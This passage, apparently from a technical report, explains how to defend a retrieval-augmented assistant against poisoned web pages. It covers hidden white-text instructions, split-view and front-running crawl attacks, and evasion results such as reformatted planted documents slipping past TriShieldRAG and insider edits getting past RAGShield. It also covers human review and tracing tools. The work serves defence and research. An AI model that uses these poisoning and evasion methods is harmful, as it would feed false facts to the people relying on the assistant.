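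The fetch record comes next. It holds the page's address, the time, the server's response, a copy of the page and a hash. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character gives a completely different result. The operator needs one hash for the raw page and another for the cleaned text, because adverts and rotating headlines change the raw page at almost every visit. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only log in which each revision becomes a new entry, so that nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, which covers the stored memory of AI agents, adds that such a log lets investigators reconstruct what the system held at an earlier time.

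Users of commercial AI search are rarely told when a page was fetched. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested ten consumer apps and the search interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google sell to developers, between September and November 2026. They put unique codes on their own pages, asked questions that only those codes could answer, and logged every request to tell fresh fetches from stored copies. No service showed its users how old a copy was, and among OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only Anthropic gave developers a fetch time. The health assistant needs a fetch record to tell residents when it last copied the city's notice.

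### Hidden text and missing text

A page can contain hidden text that software reads but people can't see. In OWASP's example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction in white text on a white background, and the screening system follows it. OWASP recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content.

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes a measure of how much a page hides:

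$$\delta = 1 - \frac{\text{length after removing hidden text}}{\text{original length}}$$

RAGShield blocks a document if $\delta$ is above 0.20 and flags it if $\delta$ is above 0.05. If 100 of the forum post's 1,000 characters were invisible, $\delta$ would be 0.10 and the gate would flag it. A longer page can contain more invisible text without being flagged, because 400 invisible characters in 10,000 give a $\delta$ of only 0.04. The cleaning step should still remove those characters if it recognises them. The design covers hidden layers and invisible page elements, but the only function Patil lists for the working code is stripping zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

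Crawlers can also miss text that visitors see, a failure that gets less attention. Many sites insert text with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. Chen and colleagues found that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI read none of this text and also missed plain text inside script blocks. About 40% of the popular homepages they checked contained one common type of script block. xAI's system also read only the first half megabyte of a long page, without notifying the user.

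If the city's site inserted its closing date with a script, a crawler that doesn't run scripts would index the notice without the date. The forum post might then be the only indexed page that answers the resident's question. An employee who checked the notice in a browser would see nothing wrong, so reviewers need to see the extracted text.

### What changed since the last approved copy

The new notice has a different hash from the approved one, so the text has changed. The hashes don't show how much it changed, because correcting a comma would have produced an equally different hash. The software therefore compares the two versions line by line and finds that "30 June" has become "15 June".

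How much a page has changed is a poor guide to whether it needs checking. The NSA quotes a finding by Carlini and colleagues that web pages have "no realistic bound on the delta between versions". A redesign can replace most of a page without changing any facts, while a harmful edit may change only one digit. Comparing vectors doesn't help either. When Patil changed a single number in each of 20 passages, the average similarity between the old and new versions was 0.9964 out of 1.

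A better rule would let the gate admit new wording automatically but hold any change to a date, fee, phone number, dose or web address on an official page. The gate would then hold the notice. The forum post has no earlier version, so it moves on to the next check.

### Duplicates, contradictions and the decision

The NSA suggests detecting duplicates in training data with hashing, clustering and fuzzy matching, which finds nearly identical texts. An index doesn't have to exclude copies. If the newspaper reprints the notice, the gate can admit the article and record the shared origin for any later vote. Several forum accounts that post the same new date within an hour are more suspicious, and the gate should hold their posts as a group. However, Lee and Kim's tests showed that a filter based on shared words misses posts that make the same claim in different language.

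To find contradictions, software has to extract the claims and compare them. The 31 August deadline in the post conflicts with both versions of the notice, and the operator has named the city as the authority on city deadlines. The gate can therefore reject the passage with that date without rejecting the whole thread, which might include a useful report about queues.

The new notice conflicts with the newspaper and the clinic's blog, but a genuine change would also do so on its first day. The conflict is therefore a reason to call the city rather than reject the page. Once someone confirms the change, the operator can mark the other two pages as out of date on this point.

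### Countering attacks on the crawl schedule

Split-view poisoning (the first two rows below) and front-running (the last two) need different countermeasures:

| What the attacker does | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a page after vetting | Hash at every fetch, and a hold on changed details | Genuine updates trigger it too |
| Buys a lapsed domain and reuses its addresses | Hold on the whole domain when its owner changes | The operator has to notice the sale |
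| Posts just before the crawl | Random crawl times, a delay and a second fetch | Posts that moderators never remove |
| Deletes the post after the crawl | Frequent re-checks, with deletions carried through to the index | Copies in caches elsewhere |

For lists of images, the NSA recommends storing a hash of each picture and discarding any download that doesn't match, which works because the pictures aren't supposed to change. Notices can change legitimately, and if the gate discarded every altered one, the assistant would keep giving the date as 30 June after it had changed. The NSA acknowledges that crawled pages have no original, curated version to hash, so the operator has to compare each page's hash with that of the last approved copy and review the page if they differ.

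The NSA suggests preventing front-running by taking snapshots in random order, or by freezing edits long enough for reviewers to examine them. Both force an attacker to keep control of the page for longer. If the crawler visits the forum at a random time each day and the August post is up for one hour, the chance of catching it is 1 in 24, or about 4%. An attacker who put the post up for an hour every day for a month would have about a 72% chance of getting it crawled at least once, since $1-(23/24)^{30} \approx 0.72$. If the gate admitted a post only after the crawler found it on two consecutive days, the chance of it being admitted during the month would fall to about 5%.

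The second fetch must leave moderators time to act. Wikipedia's editors sometimes need more than an hour, so a gap of a day is more sensible. The NSA adds that these measures depend on people who can recognise a malicious edit. If no moderator doubts the August date, the post will still be there at the second fetch and every later one.

### Deletions, failed fetches and old copies

To avoid Ask Astro's problem with deleted threads, the operator's software has to record which page each passage came from and remove all of a page's passages when the page is removed. It should also clear any stored answers based on those passages. The log can keep a copy for investigators as long as the retriever can't access it.

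A crawler may fail to fetch a page because the page is missing or because the server has a temporary fault. Servers use different codes for the two, and the gate should treat them differently. If it deleted the city's notice whenever the site went down, an attacker could remove the best evidence from the index by overloading the site. The gate can remove a missing forum post at once, but it should alert staff when an official notice is missing.

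The commercial services handled page errors badly in Chen and colleagues' tests. After a page returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic did not fetch it again during the roughly 11-hour test window and kept telling users the page was broken. OpenAI waited about 25 minutes before trying again, and even then 70% of its answers repeated the original error. xAI recovered promptly from two kinds of error but not from a "not found" response.

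Corrections were also slow. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated ones for a day or more. All three services also reused page copies fetched for one customer to answer another's question. If one of them had copied a hacked notice, people who asked after the city fixed the notice could still have received the false date.

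Websites can state how long others may reuse a page, but the three services mostly ignored this setting. From mid-October, Anthropic fetched a test page afresh for each question if the page prohibited storage. None of them checked with the server whether a page had changed since the last visit, which would have taken almost no resources. The health assistant's crawler could check the city's server for changes every few minutes and occasionally fetch pages in full in case the server's response is wrong.

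Fetching the new version of a page may not be enough to update the answers. About 60% of OpenAI's answers were still outdated after it had downloaded the updated page. Chen and colleagues could only guess at the reason, because they could not see inside the services. They consider keeping stored passages fresh an open problem when one answer combines several pages. After each approved change, an operator can at least ask the assistant for the closing date to confirm that it gives the new one.

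### How RAGShield checks documents

Patil designed RAGShield for government services and borrowed its main idea from software distribution, where programs come with proof of who built them. Each document carries a hash of its cleaned text, the name of its source, a timestamp and a digital signature. The publisher creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. RAGShield rejects documents whose signatures are missing or invalid.

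Each source also has a trust tier. Laws and official registers score 1.0, agency publications 0.8, reports by other government bodies 0.6, public comments 0.3 and unknown sources 0.1. The signature covers the hash, the source and the time but not the tier, so the operator's software should look up the tier itself. RAGShield multiplies similarity by trust when it ranks passages, much as in the earlier numerical example. Each passage inherits its document's label, and a set of passages gets the trust level of its least trusted passage.

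Signatures can't stop an employee who has a valid key, so RAGShield runs three more checks on new documents. All three use the similarity between vectors:

- The contradiction check flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that it covers the same subject but makes a different claim.
- The corroboration check counts existing documents with a similarity of at least 0.75 and flags the new one if there are too few.
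- The third check flags a document whose similarity to the average for its topic is below 0.70.

None of them identifies what a document claims. The newspaper's accurate report of the vaccination notice could easily have a similarity of 0.80 to the notice and trigger the contradiction check. A forged copy of the notice with one date changed would probably score above 0.99 and avoid the check.

Patil tested the system on 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 planted documents. The table gives attack success rates for five kinds of attack and for a sixth that Patil designed to find the system's blind spot.

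| Attack | Documents | No defence | Signatures only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
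| Insider who replaces existing documents | 20 | – | – | – | 17.5% |

Zero successes in 200 questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.9%. The full system also produced no false alarms. It adds about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question, so the added time is no obstacle.

### What the zeros are worth

In Patil's tests of RAGShield, the undefended system gave the attacker's answer to only 16 to 26 of the 200 questions (8% to 13%), depending on the attack. The rate was above 90% in most of the *PoisonedRAG* tests. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues planted five texts for every question, while Patil planted only 8 to 20 documents for all 200. RAGShield therefore had few successful attacks to stop, and the index was far smaller than most real ones.

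The results also show little about which parts of RAGShield matter. The content checks alone did as well as the full system. Against a simplified version of RobustRAG, which Patil wrote for the comparison, four of the first five attacks had a success rate of 0% and the other had 0.5%. Changing RAGShield's thresholds or ignoring trust in the ranking made no difference. Patil takes this as a sign of robustness, but it may only mean that the attacks were too weak to expose a bad setting.

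The signatures were simulated too. The test software used a code that the sender and receiver create with the same secret key, so anyone able to check a document could also have forged one. A real system would use separate keys for signing and checking. The test shows that the software rejects a wrong code, but not how well an agency would protect its keys or replace a stolen one. Patil also reports a demonstration with ten questions, on subjects such as tax deductions, that were all answered wrongly without RAGShield and correctly with it, but did not run the scenarios automatically through a deployed model.

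The 17.5% result is the most important for the health assistant. The insider replaced 20 existing passages with copies that differed by one number, such as 1789 for 1788. RAGShield treated them as part of the approved collection, so its content checks never ran. A hacker who edits the city's notice does much the same thing. Patil recommends storing a hash of each approved document, re-checking documents against the official source and requiring a new signature for every change, but did not test these measures. Re-checking wouldn't expose a hacked notice, because the official source would itself be wrong.

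The content checks also need a clean starting index. No attack succeeded when up to 2% of the starting documents were poisoned. The success rate rose to 5.7% with 5% poisoned, and to 12.9% with 10%, 15% and 20%. Patil says the rate levelled off because the checks kept working. But 12.9% is about as high as the worst undefended result in the main test, so the checks may have stopped helping almost entirely. The published error margins imply that the test used only about 70 questions, in which case the rise at 5% comes from four wrong answers. An operator who installs a gate on an existing index should still check the old pages first.

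### Why a signature can't prove a date

A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed this exact text. If a city employee typed 25 June by mistake, the signed notice would be wrong but would still pass the check. A false notice would also pass if a hacker used the city's signing software to sign it. The NSA recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but warns that they don't show whether the content is true.

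Most web pages have no signature. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but that most government documents have no such system. Web pages are also hard to sign because servers often build them anew for each visitor. Even when a page is signed, the publisher's signature no longer matches the text once it has been cleaned and split, so the operator has to verify the original first and then protect the passages with its own hashes or signatures.

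An "https" address gives weaker assurance than a signature, because its encryption confirms that the crawler reached the city's domain but not who wrote the page. RAGShield's design would cap such a page's trust score at 0.5, or at 0.6 if the operator also stored the page's hash. Agreement with several official sources would raise the cap to 0.8, and only a full signature would allow 1.0. Patil did not build the levels below 1.0.

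RAGShield's minimum trust scores could cause trouble in the vaccination case. It requires a score of at least 0.8 for medical and legal questions, but only 0.3 for questions about procedure. If the software classed the resident's question as medical, it would not use the city's own unsigned notice, and no other official body could independently confirm the date.

Patil also offers a mathematical limit on attacks by outsiders who can't forge signatures. If a share $p$ of the documents is signed, then

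$$\text{attack success} \le (1-p) \times \text{attack success without the defence}$$

When every document must have a signature, the limit is correctly zero. For a partly signed index, the proof assumes that the strength of attacks is proportional to the unsigned share. This is doubtful because *PoisonedRAG* showed that a few well-matched pages can succeed even in a huge index. If 99% of an index were signed but strangers could still add unsigned pages, the formula would predict a 99% reduction that might not occur. Signatures protect an index only if the operator excludes unsigned pages or gives them much less weight.

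### When the gate stops a true update

The biggest objection to an ingestion gate is that it delays true information. The city changed its notice on Friday 12 June. If the reviewer works only on weekdays, the new notice won't be reviewed until Monday 15 June, the last day of the programme. All weekend, the assistant will tell residents that they have until 30 June. Without a gate, the assistant could have had the right date on Friday night.

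If a hacker had changed the notice to 31 August, the same delay would have protected residents all weekend. No fixed waiting time suits both cases, and the usual warning signs don't tell them apart. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in a system's data or performance are probably natural and that abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks, but a deadline always changes abruptly. Patil expects a genuine policy change to appear in several documents, but a small city programme may announce it in only one.

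The operator can reduce the harm by changing what the assistant says during the hold. The assistant might say that the city's page now gives 15 June but gave 30 June until Friday, so residents should come by 15 June to be safe. If the date had suspiciously changed to 31 August instead, the assistant would tell them to come by 30 June. Giving the earlier date works unless a false notice says the programme has already ended, and people might stay at home as a result. In that case, the assistant should give the health department's phone number from the operator's own records, since a hacker could have changed the number on the page.

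Staff can also confirm the change through a channel that doesn't depend on the website. The city's web team could warn the operator before it edits a deadline, or an employee on call could phone the department. Either step would take minutes and would be needed only for changes to important details on official pages.

Some AI services already give answers that are hours old, so delaying a page for checks would be a smaller change than it sounds. When Chen and colleagues asked for public figures that change every few seconds or minutes, Google's answers were almost always current, but OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. A short delay with a visible warning would cause residents less trouble than an old copy that looks new.

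We don't know how often a gate would stop genuine changes. Patil reports zero false alarms, but the test included no genuine updates. OWASP concedes that telling legitimate updates from poisoning at scale remains difficult. As a fallback, it recommends strict limits on who can write to the store. Forums can't adopt such limits because they rely on open posting, so their posts will have to wait for the second fetch. A true report that the clinic ran out of vaccine this morning will therefore reach the index a day late.

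## How much can human reviewers catch, and how are missed pages found later?

The hardest cases at an ingestion gate go to human reviewers, who are slow and expensive. Suppose a large index takes in 50,000 changed pages a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a day, or about 208 people working eight-hour days. If automatic rules settle 98% of the pages, the remaining 1,000 take about 33 hours, a day's work for four or five people.

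Which pages reviewers see then matters more than how well they read them. If the rules send only half of the false pages to a person, even perfect reviewers will miss the other half. A reviewer could spot-check 300 of the other 49,000 pages at random and find nothing wrong even if 1% of the 49,000, or 490 pages a day, were false.

An attacker can also flood the queue, because a plausible page takes seconds to generate and minutes to check. Wikipedia's editors responded to this imbalance by letting administrators delete some AI-generated articles quickly, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. An operator can give each source its own queue, so that a flood of forum posts doesn't delay the city's notice. The health assistant has only four sources and might hold twenty pages a day for review, which would take 40 minutes to check.

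### Review before publication on Wikipedia

The best evidence on this kind of review comes from Wikipedia. Some language editions use FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits by new or unregistered users until an experienced editor approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Tran, Champion and colleagues (*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, 2022) studied 17 editions for the 12 months before and after each edition turned the software on.

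The study counted edits that readers could see before editors reverted them. The monthly number from users without accounts immediately fell by 1.8 standard deviations. The share of edits that editors had to revert did not clearly change, so reviewers had to keep removing bad edits. Some evidence suggested that people without accounts contributed less, but newcomers were almost as likely to return as before.

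The study counts an edit as bad only if somebody reverted it, so its figures leave out any false statement that a reviewer approved and nobody noticed later. The results show that holding edits for review hides the bad ones reviewers recognise, but they don't show what share of bad edits reviewers recognise. FlaggedRevs reviewers also look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, so they could miss a false but plausible new closing date.

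Waiting times depended heavily on staffing. The German edition had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and edits by users without accounts waited a median of two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Even when the median is short, some edits can wait much longer. German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* (2024) gives a median of 29 minutes but an average of almost 27 hours, and one edit in twenty waited more than three and a half days. That is longer than the notice the city gave when it moved its deadline from 30 June to 15 June. Reviewers should start with the pages where a delay could do the most harm, rather than take them in order of arrival.

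Operators should also expect a backlog at the start. FlaggedRevs queued old edits as well as new ones, and rejections jumped in the first month. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations in 2017, partly because configuring and maintaining the software took too much staff time.

### Recognising a plausible falsehood

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested whether people could tell hoaxes from genuine articles. They made 320 pairs from 64 successful hoax articles on English Wikipedia and 64 genuine articles that looked similar. Ten paid raters tried to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers screening pages for an index might do worse under the same restrictions, because the raters knew that one article in each pair was a hoax and reviewers have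 no such information.

The raters tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in each pair. A program that also used the author's editing history and mentions of the subject in other articles picked the hoax 86% of the time. Using only the article's appearance, it scored 47%. The researchers had paired articles that looked alike, so a low score was likely, but the gap still shows that much of the useful evidence lay outside the page.

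People also struggle to recognise AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news items on two scales, from human to machine-written and from genuine to fake. Human and AI-written items received nearly the same scores on both. The study has serious weaknesses. It used models from 2024 or earlier, and about 98% of the items were AI-written, which leaves few human-written ones for comparison. The published totals are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five items would have given more than 5,000 ratings, not the 2,318 reported.

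*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with similar results. People correctly told AI-written text from human-written text 50% to 52% of the time, and about 55% after training. Those who use language models for writing every day did much better.

For an index, though, whether a page is true matters more than who wrote it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes how Wikipedia's volunteers apply the same principle. They use AI detectors to find text worth checking, but a high score alone does not justify fast deletion. They then open the cited sources to see whether they support the text. In an article about a beetle, the German and French references were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different species.

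Nobody appears to have published a test of human reviewers screening pages before they enter a RAG index, so these figures are only a rough guide. Kumar's hoaxes were whole articles about things that didn't exist. The researchers left out single false facts in otherwise correct articles because Wikipedia has no way of tagging them. A wrong closing date is that kind of error and may be harder to spot. However, the city's reviewer can ring the health department, which the raters couldn't do.

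### Giving reviewers something to work with

A reviewer who sees the whole vaccination notice has to find the new date among several paragraphs. The gate has already compared the two versions, so it can show "30 June" and "15 June" side by side, with a link to the full text. If this cut the average check from two minutes to 30 seconds, the daily 1,000 pages would take about eight hours instead of 33. That saving is an assumption, as no published test seems to compare the two displays. But Wikipedia users blamed FlaggedRevs' confusing interface for a shortage of willing reviewers, which suggests that the display matters.

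The screen should also show evidence from outside the page. For the forum post about 31 August, that would include the account's age and earlier posts, and the date on the city's notice. Similar information helped Kumar's program, although the researchers did not test whether it would help people as much.

Fatigue can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". *Industrialized Deception* (2026), from the same group, reports that fatigue lowered the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points and that greater suspicion did not improve accuracy. These findings are hard to reconcile, since people who answer "fake" more often should catch more fakes. Tired reviewers might therefore admit more false pages or block more true ones. Five people sharing 1,000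 pages would check 200 each, well beyond the 30 at which accuracy declined, so short sessions are a sensible precaution.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

An operator can measure how many false pages reviewers catch by secretly adding known false pages to the queue. Wikipedia has been tested in a similar way. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated a small 2008 test of how well the encyclopedia corrects errors and found similar results. Testing a review queue is safer than putting errors on a public site, because software can remove each test page after the reviewer's verdict, before it reaches the index.

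Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 false pages planted as a test in a month. Their detection rate is about 80%, although with so few pages the true rate could be from 67% to 89%. If they also caught eight other false pages that month, there were probably about ten, so about two got through. This estimate assumes that the other pages were as easy to spot as the planted ones, so the test should include subtle changes to dates and phone numbers as well as crude spam.

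Some test pages should go through the whole gate instead of straight into the reviewers' queue, to measure how many the automatic rules let through without human review. The operator should also include updates known to be true, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### Second opinions and AI reviewers

For pages about medicines, fees or deadlines, the operator can require two approvals. If each reviewer misses 30% of false pages, both will miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they miss the same pages. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict. Requiring two approvals also delays more genuine pages. If each reviewer wrongly holds 10% of them, together they will hold 19% if their mistakes are independent.

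One of the two opinions could come from software. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people and AI, using ten collections of earlier judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and false headlines. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Keeping the judgements separate raised accuracy by an average of 4.45 percentage points, but required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

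The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the separate method was about 12 points less accurate than the usual one, partly because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. An attacker will look for pages that the AI gets wrong, so the average gain is a poor guide to security. When judgements disagree about a change to an official deadline, someone should check by phone rather than settle it with a casting vote.

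People can rely too much or too little on automatic flags. In Berger's data, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Ignoring good advice was the more common problem. A reviewer with 150 pages left might instead approve any page that has no warning. The software can reduce this risk by showing the conflicting sources first and its verdict only after the reviewer has recorded one.

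An AI reviewer can read all 50,000 pages, but it should take the same tests as the human staff. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), models were less accurate than people at telling genuine product reviews from AI-generated ones, and all of them were more inclined than people to answer "real". Newer models may do better, especially if they can look up other sources.

An AI reviewer that wrongly flagged 2% of good pages would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to fill the human queue. If ten false pages arrived that day and the AI flagged nine, human reviewers would have to find those nine among about 1,000 good pages.

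### Tracing a bad answer to its passage

Some false pages will get past both the rules and the reviewers, and they can last a long time. When Wikipedia editors caught a hoax, they flagged it within an hour of the first check 90% of the time. But a hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. Kumar's program found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been on Wikipedia for almost seven years. Staff therefore need to keep reviewing the index, as Trail of Bits advised.

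The search for a missed page usually starts with a complaint. For example, a resident reports that the assistant gave 31 August as the closing date, and the operator has to find out why. Asking the answering model which passages it used is not reliable enough. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on *PoisonedRAG* attacks in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the method missed 17% to 33% of the planted texts.

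Their own system, RAGForensics, starts with the resident's question and the wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the best $k$ passages for the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each passage encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
3. It sets aside the passages that do and retrieves again from what remains.
4. It stops when it has found $k$ passages that do not encourage the answer.

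The repeated search matters because removing five planted passages may bring five more into the results. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three attacks and three question collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. Results remained stable with up to 40 planted texts per question. Attackers did little better when they added the right answer to their texts or a sentence meant to mislead the checking model.

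RAGForensics does not check whether the reported answer is wrong. If somebody complained about the correct date of 30 June, it would probably flag the city's notice and the newspaper. An attacker could use the complaint button to get accurate pages deleted, so a person should confirm the error before removing anything from the index. The method would also flag the clinic's blog for an honest mistake. That flag helps the operator fix the answer but does not prove an attack.

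After removing the suspected passages, the operator asks the question again. If the model repeats the wrong answer, it probably learned it in training. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim only to cause random errors, because there is no particular false answer to look for. It also searches only the current index, so if the forum post has changed since the model gave the wrong answer, the operator needs a log of the passages the model received then.

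### Looking for attacks before anyone complains

TRACE, a system by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for attacks before the model answers. For each token in a retrieved passage, it calculates

$$\text{influence}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \rVert_2$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for the token, $x_{1:n}$ the vectors for the whole text and $y$ a standard opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much the probability of that opening would change if the token's vector changed slightly. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which many commercial services don't provide.

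TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the standard opening, and raises an alert if influential tokens again recur across passages. The recurring phrase is often the attacker's answer, so if an alert named "31 August", the operator could search for that date.

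With settings that balance missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues warn that false alarms will outnumber correct alerts when attacks are rare, so they recommend using TRACE as a first screen rather than letting it block answers by itself. At these rates, if attackers targeted ten of 10,000 daily questions, the operator would get about nine correct alerts and 1,300 false ones.

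False alarms are more common when genuine passages agree. The false-alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. At the balanced settings, a phrase must also recur in four of five passages to trigger an alert. Four genuine pages giving 30 June could therefore trigger one, but three forum posts giving 31 August would not. TRACE also cannot detect a single planted post.

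In a comparison on three small models, TRACE used more sensitive settings and detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. It was also faster, taking about one second per question on two of the models, while RAGForensics took five to nine seconds. But RAGForensics investigates answers that somebody already doubts, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Removing the page, its copies and its answers

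Once a person confirms that the August post is false, the operator should first hide its passages from the retriever, which takes effect at once and is easy to undo. The deletion rules described above then clear the page and its stored answers.

The same claim may remain in other posts, perhaps in different words. Staff can find those by searching the index for the claim and checking the account's other posts. They also need to deal with older copies of the index, because restoring a backup would bring the post back. The next crawl could also bring it back if it is still online, so the gate should record rejected pages and hold any that return.

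Deleting a passage from the original site doesn't remove the copies others have made. According to Kumar and colleagues, an invented Aboriginal god on Wikipedia ended up in at least one non-fiction book. If the newspaper has repeated the August date, its article could cause the assistant to make the same error again, so the operator has to ask the paper for a correction as well as removing the passage.

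No published study seems to measure how completely operators clean an index after an attack. Operators can at least ask the assistant for the closing date, as they would after an approved update, but in several wordings and in new sessions that don't reuse old answers. If the assistant logs which passages supported each reply, they can also count how many people received the August date and send the correct one to residents who left contact details.

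## How should the three defences be combined and tested?

An ingestion gate, trust scores and agreement checks stop different attacks. The table shows how they would probably treat a new closing date that reaches the health assistant by five routes.

| Source of the new date | Ingestion gate | Trust scores | Agreement between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false forum post | Delays it until a second fetch | Rank it below the city's notice | Usually outvotes it |
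| Several false posts in different words | Admits them if moderators leave them up | Rank them low, but they can fill the results | Often accepts them |
| Forum accounts with a good record | Admits them if moderators leave them up | Rank them above other accounts if the operator scores accounts | Accepts them if they outnumber other sources |
| Hacked city notice | Holds the changed date | Rank it first | Rejects it while other pages give the old date |
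| Genuine change to the notice | Holds the changed date | Rank it first | Rejects it while other pages give the old date |

None of the three defences distinguishes the hacked notice from the genuine change, so even when combined they can't replace a phone call to the health department.

### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that, in layered security, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. For example, if a gate that checks where pages come from misses 20% of attacks and trust scores miss 30%, together they miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%.

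But both layers rely on the identity of the source, so a false date on the city's hacked site could pass both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which is about accidents at particle accelerators, gives a formula for two barriers with a shared weakness:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \simeq q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

Here $q_{cc}$ is the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their separate miss rates. If one attack in ten comes through a hacked trusted site, the joint miss rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 15.4%, more than double the first estimate. Adding a third layer that misses 30% of the other attacks, but also accepts pages from the hacked site, lowers the rate only to 11.6%.

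Attackers, unlike accidents, choose the least defended route. If an attacker can edit the city's site, close to 100% of the false content they plant there will get past all three defences, however well those defences handle forum posts.

*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, calculates a combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of its layers and then correcting for shared failures. It estimates each layer's miss rate from earlier research instead of measuring it, so the combined rate is also an estimate.

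Trust learned from agreement shares a weakness with voting. When the three forum accounts in the earlier example won a vote with a false date, they also gained trust.

*TriShieldRAG* shows how badly layers can fail together. It screens documents, ranks them by trust and compares answers from three companies' models. Against the original *PoisonedRAG* texts on Natural Questions, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, using what they knew about the screening layer. All 500 documents passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full system, compared with 56% with no defence.

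The other two layers could not compensate because both depended on the same poisoned passages. When planted text filled the results, agreement between the three models reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the attack success rate approached 99%. Models from different companies therefore add little independence if they all read the same passages.

### What RAG-H found

In *RAG-H*, Ceraku describes a layered system for security operations centres, where analysts monitor computer networks for attacks. At ingestion, the system checks signatures, document formats and the reputation of sources. At retrieval, it shortlists documents by similarity and reorders them by how well other documents support them. It then removes lines that look like instructions to the model and has the model check its own answer. If trust is low or the evidence conflicts, an analyst must approve any action.

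Ceraku tested RAG-H on 300 security documents, 90 of them poisoned, with 100 automatically generated questions. The median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved was about 60% without the defences and about 40%, or two in five, with them. That is still dangerous, because two planted passages in five were often enough to win a vote in the tests described earlier.

Ceraku concludes that retrieval was the weakest stage, because ranking by similarity favours documents written to match likely questions. It also concludes that checks at ingestion combined with credibility scores at retrieval helped most, and that checks during answering added a smaller benefit. However, the published experiments compare only the complete system with an undefended one, so they don't show how much each layer contributed.

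The extra checks at retrieval took only milliseconds. Total response time fell because RAG-H often stopped early and gave a short refusal instead of a long answer. Accuracy also fell on both the clean and the poisoned collections, partly because the scoring counted refusals as errors. The test used simulated analyst feedback and included no attacker who adapted to the defences.

### Removing one layer at a time

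In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) tested two layers of defence separately and together. The first is a retriever trained to rank false passages lower. The second is a filter that generates an answer with all five retrieved passages, then again with each one left out, and removes the passage with the most suspicious influence. With 10% of Natural Questions documents poisoned, the attack success rate was 10.1% without a defence, 7.2% with the trained retriever alone, and 0% with the filter, whether alone or combined with the retriever.

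The filter therefore provided all the measurable protection, while the training mainly helped the system find correct documents. The filter needs six model calls per question. The tests had between 33 and 190 questions that could be attacked. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the filter can't detect coordinated poisoning, because removing one of several documents that make the same false claim hardly changes the answer.

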